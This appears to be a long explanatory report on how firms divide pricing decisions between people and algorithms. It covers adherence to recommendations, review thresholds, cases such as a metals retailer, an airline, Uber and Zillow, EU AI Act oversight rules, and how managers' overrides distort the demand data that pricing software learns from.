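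In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task, forecasting hourly bike rentals. Of the participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Charts explaining how the model worked made no clear difference, with 63.9% choosing the model when they saw the charts and 60.2% when they did not. With 280 participants, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts.

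A firm could apply the idea to prices by letting managers change each recommendation by up to 5%. If the software recommends 30, managers could charge between 28.50 and 31.50, and the firm would lose at most 4.50 in profit when the recommendation is right. But if demand has risen and a manager knows that the best price is 40, charging 31.50 would recover only about 55 of the 200 in lost profit. Dietvorst and colleagues express a similar reservation about forecasters who have important information that the algorithm lacks. Their participants had no such information and were not professional forecasters.

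Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts also does little to correct its worst errors. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to choose between forecasts from an algorithm and from another person, and told them that both were equally accurate. The algorithm's share of choices rose from 66% to 73% when participants could adjust the forecasts. But their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate overall, and they were less likely to correct large errors than small ones.

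### Whether high adherence is a good target

Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. Following a right one adds 10 to profit, following a wrong one loses 20, and rejecting either leaves profit unchanged. A manager who accepts everything has 100% adherence and adds 400. One who rejects only the 20 wrong recommendations adds 800, and one who rejects 20 right ones adds 200. The last two both have 80% adherence, so we can't tell the best of the three managers from the worst by adherence alone.

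Rewarding managers for following recommendations could also discourage them from using what they know. At Zalando, the higher-scoring overrides had been making money, and a manager under pressure to follow recommendations might not have proposed them. People can already be too ready to follow a machine. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found, in two experiments on judging criminal defendants, that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system swayed participants' judgements.

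Measured adherence also depends on what a firm counts. The hotel managers copied the recommendation in 84% of their price changes, but they put at most about one recommendation in five into effect, because the software changed its recommendations about five times as often as they changed prices. Counting only exact matches can understate adherence, because it treats small deviations, which cost very little, the same as large ones.

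Low adherence is useful mainly as a reason to find out why managers reject recommendations. If they are reacting to leftover stock, as at Zara, the firm can show them the revenue at stake. If they know about local events that the algorithm misses, the firm can add those events to the data. If they never open the dashboard, a better forecast will not help, but applying recommended prices by default might.

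A firm also needs evidence that its recommendations are good before it presses managers to follow them. Zara had evidence from a pilot, though in only two countries. IESE also reports that managers who deviated from the recommendations more often earned less revenue. This is weaker evidence, because poor sales may have both reduced revenue and led managers to cut prices. Even after the new displays, average adherence at Zara stayed below 70%, and the study does not show how many of the remaining overrides were mistakes.

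## Choosing which prices people review, and who decides

A firm can put most recommended prices on auto-accept, a setting that applies them without human review, and hold back the few where a second look is likely to help. It then has to decide which prices to hold back, who reviews them and how much power the reviewer has.

### Setting the thresholds

Reviewing a price pays if, on average,

loss from wrong prices stopped − loss from right prices rejected > cost of the reviewer's time

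The one-product firm from the earlier example charges 30 and faces demand of 100 − 2p. If the software proposes changing the price by d when demand has not changed, the new price loses 2d² in profit. If 10% of proposed changes are wrong in this way and the reviewer catches them all, review saves an average of 0.2d² per proposed change. If each review costs 5, it is worth doing only for changes of more than 5, or about 17% of the price.

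The right threshold also depends on how much a wrong price would cost and how likely the software is to be wrong. If the product sells ten times as many units, a wrong price costs ten times as much, and the threshold falls to about 1.60. If the software has so little data that 40% of its changes are wrong, the threshold for the original product falls to 2.50. A firm that uses the same percentage threshold for every product will therefore send people harmless price changes on slow sellers and miss costly ones on bestsellers.

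Suppose the reviewer also rejects a tenth of the right changes. Each of these rejections costs 2d², because the price stays at 30 when the best price is d away. That cancels nine tenths of the saving, so the threshold rises from 5 to about 16. A firm needs to know how accurate its reviewers are to set sensible thresholds.

A firm that reviews only price changes above a certain size will miss prices that should have changed but didn't. Firms can also flag unusual circumstances, such as a new product or an order unlike any before it, and check a random sample of the prices accepted automatically. If 1,000 randomly chosen prices contain no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the rest are wrong.

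The number of flagged prices has to match the staff available. Flagging 1% of Zalando's 600,000 products would give reviewers 6,000 prices. Spending five minutes on each, which leaves some time to find out why the price changed, would take 500 hours. If too many prices are flagged, reviewers can start with those with the largest expected loss.

While a price change waits for review, the firm charges either the old price (recommendation mode) or the new one (default mode). It could use recommendation mode for the largest changes and default mode for the rest, which reviewers could still reverse later.

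### A copy of each salesperson

The most detailed evidence on dividing pricing decisions between people and software comes from an American metals retailer that sells mostly aluminium. Yael Karlinsky-Shichor and Oded Netzer studied it in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*. The company offers thousands of products, cuts metal to order and has no price list. Its 17 salespeople quote a price for each order, which the client accepts or refuses. Clients rarely haggle, and the final price matched the quote in more than 99% of cases.

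The researchers built a statistical copy of each salesperson from 139,869 past pricing decisions. The copy predicts the margin, m, which is the price minus the cost of the metal, divided by the price:

log(m / (1 − m)) = client effect + weighted order and client details + error

The details include the order's weight, the cost of the metal, the market price of aluminium, whether the order needs cutting and how often the client buys. The left-hand side keeps every predicted margin between 0 and 1. The researchers left out whether clients had accepted the quotes, so each copy applies its salesperson's usual policy to every order and does not search for the most profitable price.

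An algorithm that copies people's pricing decisions can still do better than they do, because people are inconsistent. The salespeople tended to set lower margins after a day when clients had accepted many quotes, although that was no reason to charge the next client less.

The field experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes. Salespeople first entered their own prices as usual. The company then randomly assigned each quote to the treatment group, with a probability of 60%, or to the control group. For quotes in the treatment group, the salesperson received an email showing the copy's prices and could accept them, edit them or keep the original ones. For quotes in the control group, the email showed only the salesperson's own prices, so both emails prompted salespeople to reconsider their prices.

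Average profit per quoted product line was $105.11 in the treatment group and $94.16 in the control group, a gain of about 11%. If the recommendations had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Clients accepted 50.2% of the lines in the treatment group and 43.3% in the control group, while profit on accepted lines was about the same in both groups.

Some of the gain is hard to attribute to better prices. Salespeople in the treatment group moved their price towards the copy's on 19.5% of lines, but those in the control group, who could not see the copy's price, did so on 14.1%. When salespeople left a line's price alone, clients accepted it 51.9% of the time in the treatment group and 45.4% in the control group. Clients usually accept or refuse a whole quote, so a better price on one line may have helped to sell the others. Chance may explain the rest of the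 difference. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer emphasise instead that the experiment may understate what automation could achieve, because salespeople followed so few recommendations.

### Assigning each quote to a model or a person

The company would not let the copies set prices without a salesperson's approval, so the researchers simulated that. They estimated how likely clients were to accept a quote at different prices, then calculated expected profit on 11,621 quotes from the second half of 2016:

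expected profit = (price − cost) × chance that the client accepts

If the copies had priced every quote, expected profit would have been 4.9% higher than with the salespeople's prices. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from a quote's details whether the salesperson's price or the copy's would earn more. The forest assigned 68% of quotes to the copies and 32% to people, and expected profit was 7.8% higher than with salespeople alone.

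People did better on orders that were unusually small or large, on metal that was unusually cheap or expensive, and on quotes with many lines. The company already had a similar rule for its biggest orders. Managers often priced orders weighing more than 8,000 pounds, and the study excludes these orders.

They also tried a simpler rule based on the gap between the two prices. If the salesperson's margin was close to the copy's, the company would use the copy's price, on the assumption that the difference was noise. If the margins were far apart, it would keep the salesperson's price, because the salesperson probably had relevant information. They set the cut-off for each salesperson using earlier quotes. This rule raised expected profit by 6.7%. The result fits a study of sales forecasts they cite (Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2005), in which large human adjustments improved the forecasts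 and small ones did not. But the rule saves no work, because the salesperson has to price every quote before the gap can be measured, whereas the random forest can assign a quote as soon as it arrives.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Profit compared with salespeople alone |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson sees the copy's price and decides | Field experiment | +11% |
| Copy prices every quote | Simulation | +4.9% |
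| Salesperson prices quotes where the gap is large | Simulation | +6.7% |
| Random forest assigns each quote | Simulation | +7.8% |

The experimental figure is not comparable with the other three, so the table does not show that recommendations beat routing. The simulated figures come from the working paper. The researchers used the same demand model to train the random forest and to score it, which tends to make the results look better than they are. On the other hand, the demand model leaves out what salespeople learn on the phone. If a client needs metal urgently, the salesperson can charge more, but under the model the higher price is likely to lose the sale. The simulation may therefore undervalue salespeople's judgment on the orders they know most about.

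The benefit of having people price some quotes depends on who prices them. The chief executive rated eight salespeople as more expert and ten as less expert. Replacing salespeople with automated copies of themselves added $14.85 to expected profit per quote in the less expert group and $5.21 in the more expert group. Letting people price some of the quotes then added another $3.42 in the less expert group and $9.17 in the more expert group. A firm with a few very good reviewers could send difficult cases to them rather than to whoever usually serves the client.

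Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024) adds that orders from new customers benefit from a person's involvement, but the working paper gives little support for this. The researchers left clients with only one quote out of the data for their main pricing model, and whether the person or the copy did better did not clearly depend on how often a client bought. After the experiment, the company began adding the recommendations to its sales system permanently. It was also considering a website that would show some customers a price and ask others to call an agent.

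### Owners, second approvers and committees

Sending a price to a person for review helps only if that person has the authority to change it. Bertini and Koenigsberg recommend a named owner. This person need not review many prices, but should set the thresholds, know who is on duty and be able to suspend the software. Spann and colleagues also advise firms to clarify managers' roles and train managers to understand and monitor the software's output.

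Reviewers' pay can distort their decisions. At the metals retailer, salespeople earned a share of profit that increased when they reached a monthly target. Late in the month, those who had not yet reached it tended to charge less than their copies would have. Their average profit was $170 a quote, compared with $206 for quotes priced after a salesperson had reached the target. Other differences between the quotes may explain part of that gap, but a firm should be wary of letting people approve prices that help them earn a bonus.

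Some firms require a second manager's approval. If two managers each miss 20% of errors and check independently, 4% get past both. If the second just accepts the first one's decision, 20% still get past both. The second manager therefore needs separate information and enough time to use it.

An oversight committee suits decisions that affect many prices at once, such as the software's objective, its limits and the thresholds for review. Sales staff may know which clients will object to an increase, while engineers know where the forecasts are weak. According to Martin, Bertini and Koenigsberg want departments to work together more closely on pricing experiments, on monitoring how price changes affect loyalty and the brand, and on checking that pricing fits the company's wider strategy. A committee that meets once a month can't deal with an emergency, so it has to give someone else the power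 to act between meetings.

### Approving thousands of prices at once

According to Huelden and colleagues, pricing managers at Zalando approve category managers' overrides after checking only whether the overall discount fits each country's business constraints. They can approve or reject only whole groups of similar products, which can contain thousands of items.

This check can keep a country within its discount target, but it is a poor way to find a wrong price. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 products with the same full price and the same sales, all discounted by 20%, and someone enters 70% for one of them by mistake. Even if that product's sales triple, the average discount rises only to about 20.15%. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

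Even a pricing manager who spots a bad discount can reject it only by rejecting the good ones in the same batch, so the manager will probably approve the batch unless it looks wrong as a whole. The jacket discount that made sense in Italy but lost money in Germany could easily pass, because the German manager would see it only as a tiny part of an acceptable average.

Huelden and colleagues tested what happened when the company blocked category managers' overrides, so their experiments do not show how much the approval step adds. Zalando could keep batch approval for the country targets and review a few products individually. It could choose these products, for example, using its ranking of overrides by predicted margin.

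### Departments that feed one system separately

At a large American airline, three departments shared control over ticket prices. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) covers about 300,000 of the airline's flights on 470 domestic routes, using its data and the code of its pricing program. One department chose the routes and the size of the aircraft, a second set the menu of fares, and a third, revenue management, forecast demand. The program used these inputs to decide how many seats to sell at each fare.

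With two fares, the program keeps a seat for a later passenger as long as

high fare × chance of selling the seat at that fare > low fare

If the fares are $200 and $100, the algorithm holds back seats for $200 buyers until the chance of selling another one at that fare falls to 50%. A higher demand forecast makes it hold back more seats, so the $100 tickets run out sooner.

The departments' inputs often did not match. In 11.7% of cases, the program allocated seats using fares that were no longer on sale. Suppose the pricing department raises the low fare from $100 to $150, but revenue management's system still contains the $100 fare. The program holds back seats until the chance of selling the next one for $200 falls to 50%, when it should stop at 75%, so it offers too few seats at $150.

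The pricing department also set its fares without using revenue management's demand estimates. According to those estimates, raising the lowest fare on the menu would almost always have increased revenue. Revenue management, in turn, inflated its forecasts. It initially overestimated demand on 93% of flights, and the average excess was between 7% and 25%, depending on the time left before departure. A manager told the researchers that this was deliberate, because the program tends to underprice.

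In the researchers' simulations, correcting one department's input alone did not raise revenue, whether they removed the fares that were too low or made the forecasts less inflated. The one-product firm shows how this can happen. Suppose a flaw in its software lowers its price by 10%, from 30 to 27. Its analysts respond by inflating the demand forecast until the price before the flaw is 33.33, so the firm charges 30. The firm now has to correct both the forecast and the software together. If a new manager corrects only the forecast, the price falls to 27 and profit drops by 18. If the manager repairs only the software, the price rises to 33.33 and profit drops by about 22.

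The simulations cover 140 routes where the airline had no nonstop competitor, and they leave out rivals' responses. Still, Hortaçsu and colleagues found the same division of work at all major US airlines and in hotels, car rental and cruises. In such firms, each department can review its own input carefully and still miss the problem, so someone needs the authority to test changes to several inputs at once.

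Better coordination would not necessarily benefit customers. On a set of smaller routes, the researchers simulated an airline that set prices as a single decision-maker. Leisure travellers gained but business travellers lost, and overall welfare was 11% lower than under the airline's actual practice.

### Uber at London Bridge

Uber's surge pricing automatically raises fares when demand for rides exceeds the supply of drivers. It was running when terrorists attacked people around London Bridge on the night of 3 June 2017. Uber's statements and the emergency services' posts make the sequence of events fairly clear.

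| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:07pm | First emergency call |
| 10:28pm | Police post a first warning on Twitter |
| 10:37pm | Ambulance officers tell people to avoid the area |
| 10:50pm | Uber suspends surge pricing around the attack |
| 11:40pm | Uber extends the suspension to all of central London |

Bertini and Koenigsberg count 43 minutes from the first call to the first suspension. They also report that fares rose by more than 200%, which means they more than tripled, but the evidence from that night points to a smaller increase. John (2017), in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack*, quotes a user who saw a fare of 2.1 times the normal price, and a second user posted the same figure. That is a rise of 110%, so a £10 ride would have cost £21. Fares may have gone higher elsewhere in the area.

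Uber told Snopes, a fact-checking website, that the increase was automatic and that at 10:50pm it had suspended surge pricing in the area around the attack. Snopes notes that this has to be done manually. Uber did not name who made the decision. Tom Elvidge, its general manager in London, announced the suspension the next day in *London Bridge Attack* and wrote that Uber had acted "as soon as we heard about the incident". Uber also made rides from the area free and said it had paid the refunds on 4 June.

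The police posted a warning on Twitter 22 minutes before Uber suspended surge pricing, and a statement appeared on their website at 3:58am. Uber's spokesperson told Snopes that the suspension came before the first police statement, which is true only of the one on the website. IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low': Uber slammed for surge pricing during London Bridge attacks* reports that some users thought the suspension took about two hours. People who had already left the first zone could still have paid surge fares until 11:40pm, which may partly explain why it seemed to take that long.

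Uber's staff had the power to stop the surge and had used it after attacks in Westminster and Manchester earlier that year. If Elvidge's account is right, it took them most of the 43 minutes to find out that there was an emergency. An automatic alert might have shortened that time. For example, the software could notify a person on duty whenever fares in a small area double within a few minutes. Busy Saturday nights would set off false alarms, but the person could dismiss those quickly.

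With a ceiling of 1.5 times the normal fare, the £10 ride would have cost £15 at most. But a ceiling also limits the higher fares that attract drivers. Uber used the need to attract drivers to defend its prices when fares rose during a hostage-taking in Sydney in December 2014, though it later apologised for not stopping the surge immediately. After the bombing at Parsons Green in London, later in 2017, Uber again promised refunds, according to IBTimes. Refunds do not help people who saw the price and decided not to book.

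### Zillow's home purchases

People intervened late at Uber, but they were involved from the start at Zillow Offers, the American property company Zillow's business of buying homes to resell. Software estimated what a home would sell for, and analysts checked the price before the company made an offer.

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the business. It also reported a third-quarter write-down of about $304 million on its homes, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that Zillow had also offered more than both its algorithm and its analysts recommended, to buy homes faster.

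The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If the forecasts were the main problem, better data or more cautious limits might have helped. If senior managers added a premium after the analysts had finished, improving the analysts' work could not have prevented the overpayment. Suppose the software correctly values a home at $300,000, the analyst agrees, and the company then adds 5% to win more sellers. The company gives up $15,000 of its margin on that home.

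To tell these cases apart, a firm needs to record the software's price, the reviewer's price, the final price and who made each change. Managers may have good reasons to pay more for growth, but the premium is then a separate decision with its own budget and owner, and the firm should not count the higher price as one the analysts approved.

### Where the law requires a human overseer

Firms mostly choose whether a person oversees their prices. The European Union's AI Act makes an exception for life and health insurance, where it classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risks and set prices for individuals. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary retail pricing, hotel rates or air fares.

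Article 14 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for malfunctions and guard against over-relying on its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the insurer using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

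These duties do not require a person to approve every premium, so an insurer could have people review only the unusual ones. Approving premiums only in batches of thousands would be harder to defend, because an overseer who must accept or reject a whole batch has no practical way to reverse one customer's price. An insurer might face a similar objection if its overseer needs a committee's permission to stop the system.

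Insurers were originally due to take on the Act's duties for these systems in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

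## How overrides change what the algorithm learns

An overseer who replaces a price also changes the sales data the software uses to estimate demand. An override can therefore make later recommendations worse even if it raises profit at the time, or better even if it was a mistake.

### A good override that misleads the software

Suppose a car park near a concert hall has a cost of 10 per car. On ordinary nights demand is 100 − 2p, where p is the price, so it maximizes profit by charging 30, and 40 drivers park. On concert nights demand rises to 140 − 2p. The software has no concert listings and recommends 30 again, but the manager knows about the concert and charges 40. Sixty drivers park, and profit is 1,800 instead of the 1,600 it would have been at 30.

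The sales data now show 40 cars at a price of 30 and 60 cars at 40. The line through these two points is 2p − 20, so demand appears to rise with price, and the most profitable price appears to be the highest allowed. With a ceiling of 40, the software would recommend 40 every night. If the firm charged that on an ordinary night, only 20 drivers would park and profit would be 600 instead of 800. With one concert every ten nights, the firm would gain 200 on the concert night and lose 200 on each of the other nine.

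When the price changes only on concert nights, the size of the error follows from a simple formula:

estimated slope = true slope + (extra demand on concert nights / extra price on concert nights)

In this example, the estimated slope is −2 + 40/10 = 2. A smaller price increase would distort the estimate more. At a price of 33, 74 drivers park on a concert night, and the estimated slope is about 11, because the same 40 extra drivers are divided by a price difference of only 3. Price cuts can distort the estimate in the same way. If demand falls to 80 − 2p in a slow week and the manager cuts the price to 25, 30 drivers park, and the estimated slope is again 2. Zalando's category managers may produce such data when they deepen the discount on a product because it is overstocked.

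Economists call this problem endogeneity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as typical of observational data, where people's choices often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome. If the manager had left the price at 30, the software's data would have shown 40 cars on some nights and 80 on others at the same price. That variation would look like noise and wouldn't bias the slope.

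A rule that demand must never rise with price, like the one Zalando's engineers built into their model for sales campaigns, stops the algorithm from concluding that higher prices increase sales, but its estimate is still wrong. The best-fitting line that obeys the rule is flat, which implies that price has no effect on sales, so the highest permitted price still looks best.

Further overrides don't correct the estimate either. Once the software recommends 40 every night, the manager changes it to 30 on ordinary nights and accepts it on concert nights. Every price is right, but the sales data are the same as before, so the estimated slope stays at 2. The only change is that the manager now overrides the software nine nights in ten instead of one.

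### Recording the override and the reason for it

A firm that logs both the recommended price and the charged price can at least see where managers intervened, and it might leave the overridden nights out of the estimate. At first this would remove the misleading comparison, but the remaining nights all have a price of 30, so they can't be used to estimate the slope. Once the manager overrides the price on ordinary nights, excluding those nights would leave only the concert nights.

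The reason for the override is more useful. Suppose the software also tests prices of 29 and 31 on ordinary nights, when 42 and 38 drivers park. If the manager has recorded "concert" as the reason for charging 40, the firm can add a variable E, which is 1 on concert nights and 0 otherwise:

units sold = a − b · p + c · E

The ordinary nights give a = 100 and b = 2. On concert nights 60 drivers park when the price is 40, so c is 40. The software can now recommend 40 for the next concert without help, if it has the concert listings in advance.

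This estimate assumes that concertgoers are as sensitive to price as other drivers. If demand on concert nights were 180 − 3p, 60 drivers would still park at a price of 40, but the best price would be 35. To learn how sensitive concertgoers are, the firm has to try more than one price on concert nights too.

The firm needs to record why a manager changed a price as well as the change itself. A flag showing only that the price was changed would group concerts with slow weeks, and it would not be available when the software recommends a price, because the manager has not acted yet. The reasons are useful mainly because they show the firm which data to collect. They also identify overrides unrelated to demand. For example, a manager who rounds 31.40 down to 30 because round numbers are easier for the cashier has in effect run a small price test, and the firm should keep records of such changes.

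### Adding random changes to the price

Even a firm that has the right variable can put it into the model in the wrong form. Suppose the car park scores each night 0 for no concert, 1 for a small one and 2 for a large one. Small concerts bring no extra drivers, and large ones bring 40. The firm charges the best price each time (30, 30 and 40), so 40, 40 and 60 drivers park. A model that assumes each step in the score adds the same number of drivers fits these nights perfectly with 2p − 20 and gives the score no effect. It therefore wrongly predicts that raising the price by 1 brings two more drivers, even though the concerts are in the data.

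Nambiar and colleagues study this kind of error in a system that sets its own prices. The seller in their model knows features of each period, such as economic conditions, and wrongly assumes that demand changes linearly with them. The price and the forecasting error then become correlated because both depend on these features. As data accumulate, the seller's estimates can settle at values that lead to less revenue than its initial estimates did.

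Their remedy is to add a small random amount to each recommended price and estimate the slope from that random part alone:

estimated slope = difference in average sales / difference in average price

where both differences compare nights with an upward change to nights with a downward one. If the car park randomly adds or subtracts 1, the price differs by 2 between these two groups and sales differ by 4, whether or not there is a concert. The slope is therefore −2, as it should be. Fitting an ordinary line to the same nights would not work. With one concert in ten nights, the slope would still come out at about 1.6, because most of the variation in price comes from the concerts. The firm has to know which part of each price was random.

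In this example the random changes cost 2 a night in profit. Larger changes give a precise estimate sooner but cost more, so the algorithm controls their size. Nambiar and colleagues prove that the total revenue lost to learning grows no faster than the square root of the number of periods, so four times as many periods should only about double the loss. If prices must come from a fixed list, the guarantee is weaker, and the same increase in periods could multiply the loss by about two and a half. They measure the loss against the best straight-line model, whose prices may themselves earn less than the true best price.

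They also simulated the method using three years of sales from a chain of department stores. It earned 8% to 20% more revenue on average than algorithms that ignore the correlation between prices and errors. The simulated customers followed a demand model that the researchers built from the chain's data, so the gain in real stores could differ.

The simplest approach is to apply the random change after the manager has chosen a price, so that a price of 40 becomes 39 or 41. If managers see the change first, they may undo it. A manager might accept increases only on busy nights, and the accepted changes would then no longer be random. If the firm logged the changes it proposed, it can still compare cases where it proposed an increase with cases where it proposed a decrease. If managers undo half of the changes, the average price difference between these two groups shrinks from 2 to 1 and the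 sales difference from 4 to 2, but the ratio of the sales difference to the price difference is still −2.

Price tests also helped a US online retailer raise its revenue and profit in a controlled field experiment, according to Nordqvist's *Online retailer improved pricing by testing how shoppers respond to rivals* (2026). Researchers used the tests to estimate how customers respond to the retailer's prices and those of its competitors. Zhaohui Jiang and Jun Li describe the method in *Instrumenting While Experimenting* (2025). The experiment covered only one retailer, so others may not see the same gain.

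Random price changes can still mislead a firm if they happen to coincide with those of a rival whose prices it cannot see, a problem that also arises in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*. The firm then underestimates how strongly customers react to its price, as it does when the two firms' past prices have moved together.

### Forecasts that get worse with every update

In a well-known case from the airline industry, a system's own decisions distort the data it learns from. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that uses past sales of high-fare tickets to decide how many seats to reserve for high-fare passengers. But some passengers who would pay the high fare buy a low-fare ticket if one is available. When the airline offers more low-fare seats, it sells fewer high-fare tickets, lowers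 its forecast of high-fare demand, and reserves even fewer seats on the next flight.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) describe a flight with 100 seats and a low fare that is 70% of the high fare, say $70 and $100. On average, 150 people want to fly. The first 50 will buy only a low-fare ticket, the next 50 will buy either but prefer the cheaper one, and the last 50 will buy only a high-fare ticket. The airline's model leaves out the flexible passengers and assumes 75 of each of the other types.

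| Model the airline uses | Seats reserved for the high fare | Average revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 95 | about $9,650 |
| Wrong model, never updated | 70 | about $9,100 |
| Wrong model, updated after every flight | falls towards 0 | falls towards about $7,100 |

At these fares, the standard rule reserves only as many seats as the airline expects to fill at the high fare on at least 70% of flights. In this example the airline hardly ever sells more high-fare tickets than the number of seats it has reserved, so the forecast falls after a flight with weak demand but cannot rise after one with strong demand. In simulations of 2,000 flights, the number of reserved seats fell to its worst possible value even though the airline started by reserving all 100.

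A manager could interrupt the spiral with an override. If the airline's system reserved 40 seats and a manager reserved 90 on a few flights, the airline would sell nearly 90 high-fare tickets and could see that the forecast was far too low. Inflating the forecasts, as revenue managers did at the airline studied by Hortaçsu and colleagues, also counters the spiral. But as long as the model leaves out the flexible passengers, the forecasts will start falling again once managers stop either practice.

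### When an override helps the software learn

An override can also give the software information it could not get from its own prices. In a model by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang, as summarised by the consultancy CRA, early overrides are valuable for this reason, while later ones mainly correct errors.

An example shows why the timing matters. Suppose weekly demand is steady at 140 − 2p, where p is the price, and each unit costs the firm 10. The firm has always charged 30 and sold 80 units a week, so the software has no data on how strongly customers react to price. A manager wrongly believes that the price is too high and charges 26 for a week. The firm sells 88 units, and its profit falls from 1,600 to 1,408. But the software can now calculate that each increase of 1 reduces weekly sales by two units and that the best price is 40. After a one-time loss of 192, the firm earns an extra 200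 every week by charging 40 instead of 30.

A year later, the firm would be charging 40, so the same override would cost it 392, and the software would learn almost nothing from it. By then, a manager could add value only by using information the software doesn't have, such as the date of a concert.

The example also shows why the manager's judgement has to differ from the algorithm's without being too biased. A manager who agreed with the price of 30 would have added no information. A manager who insisted on 26 every week would have lost the firm 392 a week compared with the best price, however well the software estimated demand.

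The example works because demand was the same in both weeks. If the manager had cut the price because demand had fallen, the software would have learned the wrong slope, as it did at the car park. A firm should therefore encourage early variation in price rather than early overrides in general. Random tests are a safer way to get that variation because they don't depend on what the manager knows.

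### Reusing prices from before the software

A firm that introduces pricing software usually has years of earlier pricing records. Miroshnichenko argues that if people approved prices under the old system and still do, the software can learn from those records without statistical correction.

The software is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options, tracks how well each one does in given circumstances, and gradually chooses the better ones more often. It recommends a price by multiplying a market price by a factor. Miroshnichenko calls it a gated bandit because a person stands between the recommendation and the market. Old records would be very useful because a small holiday rental may have only five to eight booked nights a month, and by the paper's estimate a bandit that starts from nothing needs more than 200.

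Learning about a new pricing system from an old one's data is called off-policy learning. The usual correction, importance sampling, gives each old record a weight:

weight = chance that the new system leads to this price / chance that the old system led to it

The paper's main theorem states that if the approval process stays the same, charged prices follow the same distribution under both systems, so every weight is 1. An example contradicts this. Suppose the old system always proposed 90 and the new one always proposes 110. Managers accept 80% of proposals and charge 100 otherwise.

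| Price charged | Share of nights, old system | Share of nights, new system | Weight of an old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 110 | 0% | 80% | no old records |

The average charged price rises from 92 to 108, although the managers behave exactly as before. The paper's appendix acknowledges that if managers accept any proposals at all, the distributions match only when both systems propose the same prices, "which need not hold in general". It argues that the old records are still a valid starting point, because the bandit learns from the price charged and the result, regardless of who proposed that price.

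That weaker claim is partly right. If 60% of rooms sold at a price of 100, this is useful evidence about demand at 100 under any system. But it would be just as useful without an approval step, and it doesn't show what demand would be at 110. It is also reliable only if the records include everything that affected both the manager's choice and the bookings. Miroshnichenko's model assumes this by making the manager's price depend only on circumstances that the software can also see. If managers charged 100 only when they knew of a local festival, the approval step would cause the old records to overstate demand at 100.

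The paper also misinterprets its Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the prices charged under the old and new systems. It reports a p-value of 0.000 as "indicating strong match". The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of prices came from the same distribution, so a value that rounds to 0.000 is strong evidence that they came from different ones. Even a high p-value would show only that the test had found no difference.

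The data cover 1,461 nights at one property with two rooms, from April 2022 to April 2026. To calibrate the software, Miroshnichenko gives booked nights a weight of 1 and unbooked nights a weight of −0.5. A negative weight makes the fit count as better the further the line is from that record, rather than making the record count for less. The paper reports 85 booked nights, so the negative weights far outweigh the positive ones, and the formula as printed has no best solution.

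In simulations, starting with the old data reduced the bandit's cumulative loss over 200 nights by 6.4% compared with starting from nothing, while applying the standard correction, importance sampling, increased it. Miroshnichenko acknowledges that the simulated demand was itself fitted to the old data, which may favour the method. The result still illustrates a drawback of importance sampling, which left the equivalent of only about 52 useful nights out of 1,097 because most old prices were unlikely under the new system. A firm can use its old records as a rough first guess and test new prices before relying on them.

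The paper rightly recommends recording the circumstances, the recommended price, the charged price and the result for every night. Without the recommended price, a firm cannot calculate the weights or distinguish the manager's decisions from the software's.

### Estimating demand from managers' delays

Researchers can use such logs to estimate how customers react to price without running tests. In *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner rely on the delay with which hotel managers tend to follow the software's recommendations.

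Suppose demand for a room type rises from 100 − 2p to 140 − 2p on a Monday. The software detects the increase and raises its recommended price from 30 to 40, but the manager doesn't open the dashboard until Thursday.

| Days | Recommended price | Price charged | Rooms sold per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Monday to Wednesday | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| From Thursday | 40 | 40 | 60 |

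The delay has the same effect as a price test, because demand was the same on Wednesday as on Thursday and only the price changed. Sales fell by 20 when the price rose by 10, so the slope is −2. Comparing the days before Monday with those from Thursday gives a slope of +2, the same mistake as at the car park.

Comparing days just before and after a price change suits products that sell often and in large numbers. At the nine hotels in the study, bookings were too infrequent, so this comparison gave noisy results. The researchers instead used all the bookings and controlled statistically for the recommended price and many other recorded conditions. The recommended price is a proxy for what was known about demand, so most of the remaining variation in price comes from how promptly managers acted.

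Guests who booked very early were the most sensitive to price, and those who booked 21 to 50 days before their stay were the least. At the largest hotel, about a third of customers were willing to delay booking in the hope of a better price. If some guests who refuse a high price come back a week later, a price test that lasts only a few days overstates how many bookings the higher price loses.

The method assumes that the software has all the information about demand that the manager has. This is more plausible because the supplier trains hotels to pass on local news, but it may not always hold. If the manager opened the dashboard on Thursday because of news about a festival, demand and price would have risen together, and the estimate would be biased. In their later study of why hotel managers seldom change prices, Garcia and colleagues assume that managers do get information the software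 lacks. Such information doesn't bias the estimate if it concerns only costs, because a price change made for that reason is unrelated to demand.

A hotel that switched to full automation would eliminate these delays and the profit losses they cause. To keep learning from delays, it could delay a random share of the recommended price changes by a few days.

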